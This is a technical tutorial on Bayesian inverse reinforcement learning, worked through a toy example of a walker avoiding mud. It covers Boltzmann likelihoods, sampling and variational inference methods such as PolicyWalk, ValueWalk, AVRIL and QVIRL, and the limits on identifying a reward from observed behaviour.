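In the Boltzmann model, the odds of taking action a instead of b are exp(β (Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))). They depend only on the difference in value, so a mistake becomes rarer as it loses more value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions an alternative in which a person errs with the same probability however much value the mistake loses. If a walker errs one time in ten, "long" has a probability of 0.9 whether the mud cost is 1 or 3, so the choice can't help us tell the two apart. The Boltzmann model can distinguish them, because the long way is better by 0.09 when the mud cost is 1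 and by 1.89 when it is 3.

For a list D of observed state-action pairs (s_i, a_i), the likelihood is a product:

p(D | θ) = Π_i p(a_i | s_i, θ).

Ramachandran and Amir base the product on two assumptions. The first is that the agent tries to maximise its return, so it doesn't take actions just to explore. The second is that its policy is stationary, so earlier events don't affect its choice in a given state. The order of the observations then doesn't matter. The data can also consist of incomplete walks or scattered state-action pairs, as Brown and Niekum (2017) point out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

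The product overstates the evidence when choices depend on each other. A walker who picks a route on the first day and then repeats it out of habit has made one decision, but the observer counts every walk as a separate decision.

Brown and Niekum cite several studies in which the formula predicted people's actions well or helped machines learn from human demonstrations. The formula suits people whose mistakes are random, but *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating systematic mistakes as random can give worse results than keeping the prior.

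### One walk and three mud costs

Suppose the observer considers only the mud costs 0, 1 and 3, assumes that β is 2, and sees the walker take the long way once. The long way is worth 7.29 and the short way 8.1 − 0.9θ. For a mud cost of 1, the likelihood is

exp(2 × 7.29) / (exp(2 × 7.29) + exp(2 × 7.2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.18)) = 0.545.

The table gives the posterior for a uniform prior and for a prior of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which someone might hold if they think few people mind mud.

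| Mud cost θ | Q*(Start, short) | Likelihood of "long" | Posterior, uniform prior | Posterior, prior 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 7.20 | 0.545 | 0.323 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 5.40 | 0.978 | 0.579 | 0.186 |

The two observers now disagree about which mud cost is most probable only because they started from different odds. They saw the same walk and used the same behaviour model, so the walk multiplied both observers' odds of a mud cost of 3 against 0 by 0.978 / 0.165 = 5.9.

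More walks reduce the disagreement. After five walks along the long way, the second observer's posterior is 0.002, 0.139 and 0.859, so both observers find the highest mud cost most probable. If the fifth walk had gone through the mud instead, the second observer's posterior would be 0.066, 0.799 and 0.135. One short walk changes the posterior this much because a walker with a mud cost of 3 would take the short way only about once in 45 walks.

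The walker also acts in Path 1, Path 2 and Goal. Both actions have the same effect there, so each has a probability of one half whatever the mud cost is. These factors of one half are the same in every row, so they cancel when we divide by p(D).

### What β does

The rationality coefficient β runs from zero to infinity. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of an agent that never makes mistakes. The table shows how β changes the posterior after the agent walks the long way once, starting from a uniform prior.

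| β | Mud cost 0 | Mud cost 1 | Mud cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.313 | 0.441 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.323 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.415 | 0.584 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A higher β makes the walk stronger evidence against a mud cost of 0, but it doesn't always help to distinguish 1 from 3. The odds of 3 against 1 rise from even at β = 0 to 1.8 at β = 2, then fall back to even as β increases further. A perfectly rational walker always goes round whether the mud cost is 1 or 3, so the observer learns only that it is above 0.9. Occasional mistakes give information about the size of the mud cost, because the walker makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

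The formula contains β and the rewards only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration task in which the observer knows the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates β by choosing the value whose predicted policy is closest to the person's actual policy. If we know that a walker's mud cost is 3 and the walker takes the short way on one day in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 against the short way, and β is log 9 / 1.89 = 1.16. We could then use this β for the same walker on another map, assuming the walker is equally reliable there.

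Without a calibration task, the observer has to guess β or put a prior on it. Bajgar and colleagues tested their variational method in small grid worlds and found that a guess slightly below the true β generally did less harm than one slightly above it.

### The sum over actions

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula makes the action probabilities add up to one, but it depends on θ, so it can't be treated as a constant. When the walker takes the long way, all the information about θ is in the denominator. The long way is worth 7.29 whatever the mud cost is, so the numerator is exp(14.58) in every row of the earlier table, and an observer who dropped the denominator would learn nothing from the walk. The short way would have been better for a walker who doesn't mind mud, and that is the only reason going round is evidence of a dislike of it.

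The table compares the posteriors with and without the denominator, for a uniform prior and β = 2.

| Observed action | Denominator | Mud cost 0 | Mud cost 1 | Mud cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | kept | 0.098 | 0.323 | 0.579 |
| long | dropped | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| short | kept | 0.636 | 0.347 | 0.017 |
| short | dropped | 0.855 | 0.141 | 0.004 |

Without the denominator, each walk through the mud would lower the estimated mud penalty, but walks round it would never raise it. The observer would also favour inflated rewards. Adding 1 to every reward does not change the agent's choices, but it raises every action value by 10 and multiplies the numerator by e^20, or about 485 million, for each observed action.

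Ramachandran and Amir's paper is ambiguous on this point. It divides by a normalising constant Z without writing Z as a sum over actions, then absorbs Z into the constant that normalises the posterior. Later papers, such as Brown and Niekum's, write out the sum.

### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The walker's record also contains the states that followed each action. The probability of a whole walk is

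ρ0(s_0) × Π_t p(a_t | s_t, θ) T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

If the observer knows T and ρ0, these factors are the same for every θ, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule. For example, suppose the mud holds walkers for another step half the time, and we see it hold one walker. The factor of one half is the same for walkers who hate mud and walkers who love it, so the extra step is not evidence about this walker's tastes.

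The transition probabilities T still matter, because we need them to compute Q*. If the observer is uncertain about T, its factors in the likelihood no longer cancel. Each observed step is then evidence about T, and the observer has to infer T and θ together. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this by adding a prior over T, keeping the factors of T in the likelihood, and sampling T and θ together.

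### Maximum-entropy models

Another common behaviour model assumes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent again chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), but with soft values in place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V_soft(s′),

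V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a)).

The second equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation. A Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, while an agent with soft values expects to keep varying its actions and includes the bonus for doing so in its values.

In the mud example, the two models give the same probabilities because every state after Start offers two equivalent actions, which adds the same bonus to both routes. Suppose one of the two actions in Path 1 now leads over a cliff, and no walker ever takes it. Q*(Start, long) is still 7.29, but the soft value of Path 1 falls by (log 2)/β, or 0.35 at β = 2, because only one usable action remains there. For a mud cost of 1, the probability of the long way drops from 0.545 to 0.391 under the soft model and does not change under the Boltzmann model. An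 observer who used the soft model would therefore treat the choice of the long way as stronger evidence of a dislike of mud than before.

Researchers mostly use the maximum-entropy model to find a single best estimate. If the reward is linear in features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each feature's weight is the agent's average discounted total of that feature minus the total the model predicts. The algorithm computes the soft values, compares the totals, adjusts the weights and repeats. If the model's walker goes through the mud more often than the real one, the algorithm raises the mud penalty. For a walker who takes the short way one time in ten, the penalty settles at 2.12 when β is 2. For a walker who always goes round, it keeps rising, because a higher penalty always fits slightly better. A prior that makes very high penalties improbable prevents this.

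Gleave and Toyer point out that matching discounted totals does not quite correspond to an ordinary likelihood. It weights the log-probability of an action t steps into a walk by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 an action 22 steps in counts about a tenth as much as the first. An observer who wants a posterior should give every action full weight.

An older version of the model makes the probability of a whole course of events proportional to exp(return). This agrees with the soft values if nothing happens by chance. Otherwise, Gleave and Toyer warn, it implies that the agent seeks risk. Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 2 or toss a fair coin for 4 or nothing, and β is 1. Both options are worth 2 on average, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. The older model, with the coin's probabilities multiplied in, gives weights of e² = 7.4 to the sure reward, ½e⁴ = 27.3 to winning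 the toss and ½ to losing it. In effect, it treats the person as able to influence the coin, and predicts that they will gamble 79% of the time and win 98% of those gambles.

### From enumeration to sampling

If Θ is finite and small, we can compute the posterior exactly by enumeration. For each θ, we solve the process, look up the probability of each observed action, and multiply the prior by these probabilities. We then divide each product by the sum of the products over all θ. If we store the action values, a new observation needs only one look-up for each θ.

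Enumeration also works for one or two continuous parameters if we divide their range finely enough. For a mud cost between 0 and 10 with a uniform prior, observing one walk along the long way reduces the probability that the short way is best from 9% to about 3%. But with ten values for each parameter, six unknown rewards require solving the MDP a million times, and a separate unknown reward for each of the 64 states in an 8 by 8 grid requires solving it 10^64 times.

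Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid listing every possibility. They take a random walk through the reward functions and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step, the method proposes a new θ and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(D | θ_new) p(θ_new) / (p(D | θ_old) p(θ_old))).

If the sampler rejects the proposal, it stays where it is. With the three mud costs and a uniform prior, it always accepts a move from 1 to 3 and accepts the reverse move with probability 0.545 / 0.978 = 0.56. The formula contains only a ratio, so p(D) cancels and we never have to compute it.

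Ramachandran and Amir's method, PolicyWalk, takes such a walk on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random reward vector and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the new rewards. If another action now beats the policy's choice in some state, improve the policy by policy iteration.
4. Accept or reject the new rewards, then return to step 2.

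The method saves time in step 3 because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, so they take little computation to update, and because a small change in the rewards usually leaves the optimal policy the same or nearly so. It still has to confirm or find the optimal policy for every proposal, and small steps make successive samples very similar. If each proposal changes one reward by a twentieth of its range, a random walk needs roughly 400 changes to a reward to cross that range. With 144 states, that is about 58,000 steps.

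Ramachandran and Amir used PolicyWalk in their main experiment, where it outperformed Ng and Russell's method. They also checked the posterior in a process with 16 states. They collected the randomly generated rewards that had led the agent to behave in the same way, and plotted them beside PolicyWalk's samples for two of the states. The two sets of points looked alike, but they reported no measure of how closely the sets matched.

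The paper also contains a proof that PolicyWalk converges quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes a uniform prior and drops the normalising constant, leaving only the exponent β Σ_i Q*(s_i, a_i) without the sum over actions. This changes the distribution, as the mud example shows. The proof can be repaired because the correct log-likelihood also varies by no more than a constant under the proof's other assumptions.

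One of those assumptions, that every reward is at most of order 1/N, is more restrictive. Scaling all rewards down to meet it changes the likelihood unless β increases to compensate, though Ramachandran and Amir argue that no generality is lost because the optimal policy stays the same. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 1/1,000, γ = 0.9 and β = 2, an agent with two actions takes the better one at most 51% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers agents that act almost at random. With 100 observed actions, rewards of up to 1, and the same γ and β, the proof's bound on the number of steps contains a factor of e^8000. PolicyWalk may well converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't imply that it does.

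### Sampling values instead of rewards

Computing Q* from a reward function requires planning, but the reverse calculation is short. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over next states s′. If the value of Mud is 8 and the value of Goal is 10, the reward in Mud is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. ValueWalk, the method in Bajgar, Abate and colleagues' paper, uses this shortcut. It proposes action values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and then computes the rewards to find their prior probability. If the reward depends only on the state, it samples state values instead, so that there are as many values as rewards.

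Because the prior is a density over rewards, it needs a correction when we sample Q* values instead of rewards. For a state that leads only to itself, R = (1 − γ)Q*, so at γ = 0.9 a range of Q* values ten units wide corresponds to a range of rewards one unit wide. In general, the correction is the determinant of I − γP, where P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the optimal policy. The determinant changes only when the optimal policy does, and leaving it out made little difference to the samples.

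ValueWalk also takes larger steps than PolicyWalk because it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior density to distant proposals that are still probable. This requires a smooth density, so ValueWalk replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods' speed on square grids. Successive samples resemble each other, so the table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, meaning as much information as one independent sample provides. The second row is PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added.

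| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. At this size, better proposals make sampling faster by a factor of 13, and sampling values instead of rewards makes it faster by a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly in statistical tests for any of the nine rewards.

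In that grid, the agent started in one corner and walked to a final cell worth 10, avoiding a cell worth −30. The posterior for the final cell's reward included positive and mildly negative values, because an agent may head there either to collect a reward or to escape unpleasant cells. The samples also showed that the final cell's reward could be negative only if the rewards of other cells were negative too, which a separate range for each reward would not show.

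For worlds with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q*. If the observer has only recorded transitions, ValueWalk also replaces the average over next states with the single recorded next state, and it then no longer samples from the exact posterior. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained with ValueWalk reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than agents trained with a faster approximate method. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for the faster method.

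### Learning the likelihood from other agents

Another way to avoid repeated planning is to estimate the likelihood from examples. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that the observer already has recordings of several agents whose reward functions are known. To estimate the probability of "long" for a mud cost of 1, the method uses the recorded choices of walkers with mud costs near 1, giving the most weight to those with the closest mud costs. It needs neither Q* nor the Boltzmann formula.

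Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the true reward function and those equivalent to it. They call this the first such guarantee for a Bayesian IRL method. In practice, the method needs examples with rewards similar to the unknown one, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of reward parameters. Known rewards are also hard to obtain. For medical decisions, Mandyam and colleagues suggest getting them from clinicians' notes, which often state the goal of a treatment.

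### Variational approximations

Variational methods turn inference into optimisation. The observer chooses a convenient family of distributions q, such as normal distributions, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the logarithm of the ratio of q to the posterior. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

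We can't compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because it contains p(D). But *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to get round this by substituting Bayes' rule:

KL(q, posterior) = log p(D) − { E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q, prior) }.

Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, we can minimise the divergence by maximising the expression in braces, called the evidence lower bound. Its first term is larger when q favours reward parameters that make the observed behaviour likely, and its second term penalises q for differing from the prior. For one walk along the long way and a uniform prior over the three mud costs, the bound is −0.810 if q is the prior and −0.575 if q is the exact posterior. The second value equals log p(D), which the bound can't exceed for any q.

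Chan and van der Schaar (2021) brought this approach to Bayesian IRL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They objected that a sampling method has to solve a planning problem for every proposal. When each solution means training a neural network, which can take hours, thousands of proposals are out of the question. Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other gives a single estimate of the action values. AVRIL maximises

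Σ log p(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ Σ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)),

where each sum runs over the recorded steps and the action probabilities in the first term come from the second network. That term doesn't contain the reward, as *X-KD* (2026) points out. Only the last term connects the two networks, by making the reward implied by the action values probable under q. The number λ sets the strength of this connection.

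Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to records of patients in intensive care, using only the recorded data. It predicted whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator slightly more accurately than the methods they compared it with. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Since nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, these results can't show whether the posterior was right. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapts the method to language models.

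On the 3 by 3 grid, AVRIL's posterior for some rewards was about four times narrower than that of ValueWalk, which uses sampling. AVRIL's posterior also made the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous cell extremely improbable. This happens because AVRIL uses a single estimate of the action values, which leaves the rewards little room to vary. The results also depend heavily on λ. In later tests by the ValueWalk team on a similar grid, λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while λ = 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight of the nine states. Chan and van der Schaar's paper gives no rule for choosing λ.

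### Q-based Variational IRL

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), a later method by Bajgar and colleagues, combines the speed of variational methods with ValueWalk's use of action values. It approximates the posterior over Q* with a joint normal distribution, from which it derives the distribution of the rewards. A network takes a state and an action and returns a mean, a standard deviation and a list of coordinates. State-action pairs with similar coordinates get strongly correlated values.

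These correlations are essential because a walk can leave the observer unsure about both action values at Start but fairly sure about their difference, since adding the same number to both doesn't change the probability of either action. The Bellman equation also links the values of successive states.

QVIRL relies on several approximations. One is needed because the formula for the reward contains a maximum over action values, and the maximum of normal variables is not normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable, using formulas Charles Clark published in 1961. For two independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. A cruder approximation, which uses only the action with the higher mean, would give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It fails where the observer is unsure which action is best, but Bajgar and colleagues found that it works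 well in most cases, and they recommend it as a starting point for programmers.

Another approximation concerns the likelihood. The observer has to average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain action values, and this average has no known closed form. For two actions whose values differ by d on average, with variance v, QVIRL uses

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βd / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))).

With β = 2 and d = 1, the better action has a probability of 0.88 if the observer is certain of the values, but 0.79 if v is 1. In a comparison with 10,000 random draws, the formula was reasonably accurate, though less so when the two values were weakly correlated. QVIRL then takes the logarithm of this average probability, whereas the evidence lower bound requires the average of the logarithms, so QVIRL optimises a close approximation of the bound.

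Bajgar and colleagues tested the result on 100 random 8 by 8 grids. For each grid, they gave the methods five walks of five steps by a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 2. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. They also gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version doesn't use, and chose the best λ for it on separate grids.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
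| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Agent's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return when planning with the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |

The last row uses a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100. QVIRL's intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, while AVRIL's were much too narrow. In the third row, QVIRL's predictions of the agent's actions were only slightly closer to the reference than AVRIL's. QVIRL's intervals can have the right width on average even if the posterior is wrong in particular states. The tests gave every method the true β and the prior from which the rewards were drawn, so they measure errors in computation but not in the assumptions.

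QVIRL can also learn from raw screen images. Bajgar and colleagues gave it 20 games of Atari Pong and 20 of Atari Space Invaders, all recorded from a trained program. In Pong, QVIRL scored 19.7 points on average, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that produces no posterior, and −5.2 for AVRIL. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and AVRIL 658. For actions in games the methods had not seen, QVIRL's average log-likelihood was −2.1 in Pong and −5.2 in Space Invaders, compared with −12.4 and −9.0 for IQ-Learn. QVIRL was therefore confidently wrong much less often. But if these figures are averages per action, even QVIRL's are poor, because guessing evenly among the six standard actions of either game would score −1.8.

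No sampling method can handle worlds of this size, so there was no reference posterior for the Atari games, and the evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from the small grids. In continuous worlds, the method also evaluates the prior only on batches of recorded states and needs a weight, again called λ, to balance the prior against the behaviour. A normal distribution is also symmetric, which the true posterior often is not. For example, seeing a walker go round the mud rules out low mud costs but hardly limits high ones, so the posterior for the mud cost has a long tail towards high values. ValueWalk found a strongly lopsided posterior for the dangerous cell in its small grid.

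## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

Even an exact posterior can stay wide no matter how long the observer watches. If two reward functions lead an agent to choose every action with the same probability in every state, any record of its behaviour is equally likely under both, so more data can't distinguish them. A feature of the reward is identifiable if it is the same for all reward functions that produce the same behaviour under the assumed behaviour model, in which case unlimited observation would determine it.

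### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Suppose Goal is worth 10, the walker is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and the observer doesn't know the mud penalty θ. θ is identifiable because the proportion of walks through the mud falls steadily as θ rises. If the true value of θ is 1, an estimate from 100 walks is typically off by about 0.11, and an estimate from 10,000 walks by about 0.011.

Now suppose that the observer doesn't know the reward at Goal either. Call it w. The short way is worth 0.81w − 0.9θ and the long way 0.729w, so the walker's choice depends only on the difference

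0.081w − 0.9θ.

This difference is −0.09 for a walker with w = 10 and θ = 1, and also for one with w = 20 and θ = 1.9. Both take the short way on 45.5% of walks. Ten thousand walks would give us a precise estimate of the difference, but we still couldn't tell the two walkers apart.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure error in a way that separates these two kinds of uncertainty. For rewards that are linear in features, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded walks. Their measure counts errors more heavily the more they affect behaviour, and ignores errors that don't affect it. Overestimating w by 10 and θ by 0.9 would count as no error on the muddy map.

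### Constants, scale and shaping

A constant reward makes every policy optimal. Adding a constant c to every reward changes no choice, because it adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, warns that adding a constant is safe only if the length of the process is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose the walker receives c in every state except End, and so only during the walk. The long way takes one more step, so it gains an extra 0.729c. A walker who doesn't mind mud prefers the short way by 0.81, so any c above 1.11 reverses the choice.

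Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it has the same effect as multiplying β by the same number, so an observer who doesn't know β can't recover the scale of the rewards.

Another change, called potential shaping, is harder to spot. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

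Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials cancel except for −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state. The returns of all trajectories from s_0 therefore change by the same amount, and every policy keeps its rank. The cancellation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

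For example, suppose Mud has a reward of −1, and we give it a potential of −11 and every other state a potential of 0. Stepping into the mud now has a reward of 0.9 × (−11) = −9.9, and moving from Mud to Goal has a reward of −1 + 11 = 10. Together they contribute −9.9 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.9 to the return, the same as the original −1 did after discounting. A walker who strongly dislikes stepping into mud but enjoys crossing it would therefore behave the same way as one who mildly dislikes mud.

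### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues found all the rewards that fit a given policy, for an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for varying its actions. Write λ = 1/β for the weight of the bonus, and let π be a policy that takes every action with positive probability. Their Theorem 1 states that for any function v that gives each state a number, there is exactly one reward function,

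f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′),

for which π is the agent's best policy and v gives the values of the states.

The formula comes from rearranging the agent's choice probabilities. The agent takes action a with probability exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / λ), so Q_soft(s, a) equals λ log π(a | s) + V_soft(s). Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward. To check that v really can be any function, we put f into the equation for soft values:

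λ log Σ_a exp((f(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)) / λ) = λ log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(v(s) / λ) = v(s).

The last step holds because the action probabilities add up to one. The equation has only one solution when γ is below one, so v must be the agent's value function.

The theorem leaves one free number per state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 6 of 12 numbers free in the mud example and 16,384 of 65,536 on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

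The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward of an action proportional to the logarithm of its probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward to represent the whole set of equivalent ones. For the walker with w = 10, θ = 1 and β = 2, it gives −0.30 for "long" and −0.39 for "short" at Start, and −0.35 for both actions everywhere else. This reward reproduces the walks perfectly with only a slight preference for "long" over "short" at Start, and no special reward for Goal or penalty for Mud. If someone moved the mud to the long way, it would predict no change in behaviour.

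Kang traces the non-identifiability result to a 2002 paper by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and notes that the problem remains however rich the data are. Economists often resolve it by setting the reward of one reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to fix the free numbers. The resulting reward is only as credible as the assumption that the reference action has the same reward in every state.

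Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have recently extended the result to processes with infinitely many states and actions, and *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends it to two players, one of whom responds to the other. If an observer sees only one fixed pair of policies, the equations that link behaviour to the reward may have no unique solution, in which case the observer cannot recover the exact reward. The paper aims instead for a reward under which the responding player reacts in approximately the same way.

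### Boltzmann-rational and optimal agents

Skalse and Abate allow rewards of the form R(s, a, s′), which adds another kind of ambiguity. In the stepping-stone example, a walker falls into the stream on one crossing in ten. The walker's behaviour depends only on the average reward of a crossing, so changing the rewards for dry crossings and falls doesn't affect behaviour as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call such a change redistribution, and prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for agents with soft values.

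Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent determine the whole ranking there.

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals much less. Suppose the walker can also stay at home, which is worth 0, and Goal is again worth 10. With a mud cost of 1, the long way is worth 7.29 and the short way 7.2. With a mud cost of 10, the short way is worth −0.9, less than staying at home. A perfectly rational walker always takes the long way in both cases. If a landslide closes the long way, the walker with a mud cost of 1 will wade through the mud and the one with a mud cost of 10 will stay at home, but we could not have predicted this difference from any record of earlier walks. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, some reward functions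 share all their optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

Even if behaviour is Boltzmann-rational, a reward that fits it is not guaranteed to predict behaviour once the environment changes. If we add M to the reward for a dry crossing and subtract 9M from the reward for a fall, the average reward stays the same when one crossing in ten ends in a fall, so M does not affect behaviour and cannot be inferred from it. If the walker starts to fall on 11 crossings in a hundred, the average changes by −0.1M. A walker with a very large positive M will now avoid the stones, and one with a very large negative M will seek them out, although both behaved identically before. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as two rewards can be. The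 same is true for a change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. A prior that rules out huge values of M limits how much these rewards can disagree.

These results assume that the agent discounts a reward t steps away by γ^t. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study other rules, such as hyperbolic discounting by 1/(1 + kt), which fits people's choices better. Under such a rule, an agent can make a plan and later abandon it. Suppose k = 1 and an agent can join a gym now (reward −1), exercise one step later (−16) and get the benefits one step after that (30). Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent goes home. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited data on the behaviour of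 such agents are generally not enough to work out which policy is optimal under the agent's reward.

### The prior's lasting influence

If behaviour can't distinguish between certain rewards, the prior decides between them permanently. Write θ for all the reward parameters together, and g(θ) for the only feature of them that affects behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ | D) = p(D | g(θ)) p(θ) / p(D).

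For all values of θ with the same g(θ), the likelihood is the same number. It cancels when we compare these values with each other, so

p(θ | g, D) = p(θ | g).

We can learn the correct value of g from the data. For any two parameters that share this value, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much data we collect.

On the muddy map, the parameters are w and the mud cost, which we again call θ, and g is 0.081w − 0.9θ. Suppose the observer's prior is uniform, with w between 0 and 20 and θ between 0 and 10. Unlimited walks by the walker with w = 10 and θ = 1 show that g is −0.09, which leaves the line

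θ = 0.1 + 0.09w.

The posterior spreads evenly along this line, from w = 0 and θ = 0.1 to w = 20 and θ = 1.9. The distribution of w is the same as before, so the observer has learned nothing about w. The range of θ has shrunk from 10 to 1.8, partly because the prior excluded values of w above 20. If the prior had allowed w to reach 100, θ could be as high as 9.1.

This matters when the map changes. The table lists three pairs of values on the line, with the probability that each walker takes the short way on the original map and on a longer one. On the longer map, the long way has three Path cells instead of two.

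| w | θ | Original map | Longer map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.455 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.455 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.455 | 0.939 |

Suppose two observers consider only these three pairs. One gives them equal prior probabilities, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from top to bottom. However many walks they see on the original map, neither observer's probabilities will change, so the probabilities they assign to the short way on the longer map will stay at 0.79 and 0.71 respectively.

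Other predictions don't depend on the prior. If someone leaves a tip worth 0.5 in the mud, the value of the short way rises by 0.45 for all three walkers, and all three will then take it on 67% of walks. On this map, we can predict the effect of a known addition to the reward without knowing w or θ separately.

### A second map

An observer who also watches the walker on the longer map can separate the two numbers. The long way there is worth 0.6561w, so the choice depends on

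0.1539w − 0.9θ.

Suppose β is 2 and the walker takes the short way on 45.5% of walks on the original map and 78.2% on the longer one. The log odds are −0.18 and 1.278, and dividing them by β gives −0.09 and 0.639. Subtracting one equation from the other removes θ and leaves 0.0729w = 0.729, so w is 10. Putting this back into either equation gives θ = 1.

If the observer doesn't know β, they can't determine the scale of the rewards. A walker with β = 1, w = 20 and θ = 2 behaves exactly like the one above on any map. The observer can still learn from the two maps that the penalty for a step in the mud is a tenth of the reward for reaching Goal, and this ratio is enough to work out the best route on any map of mud, dry cells and a goal.

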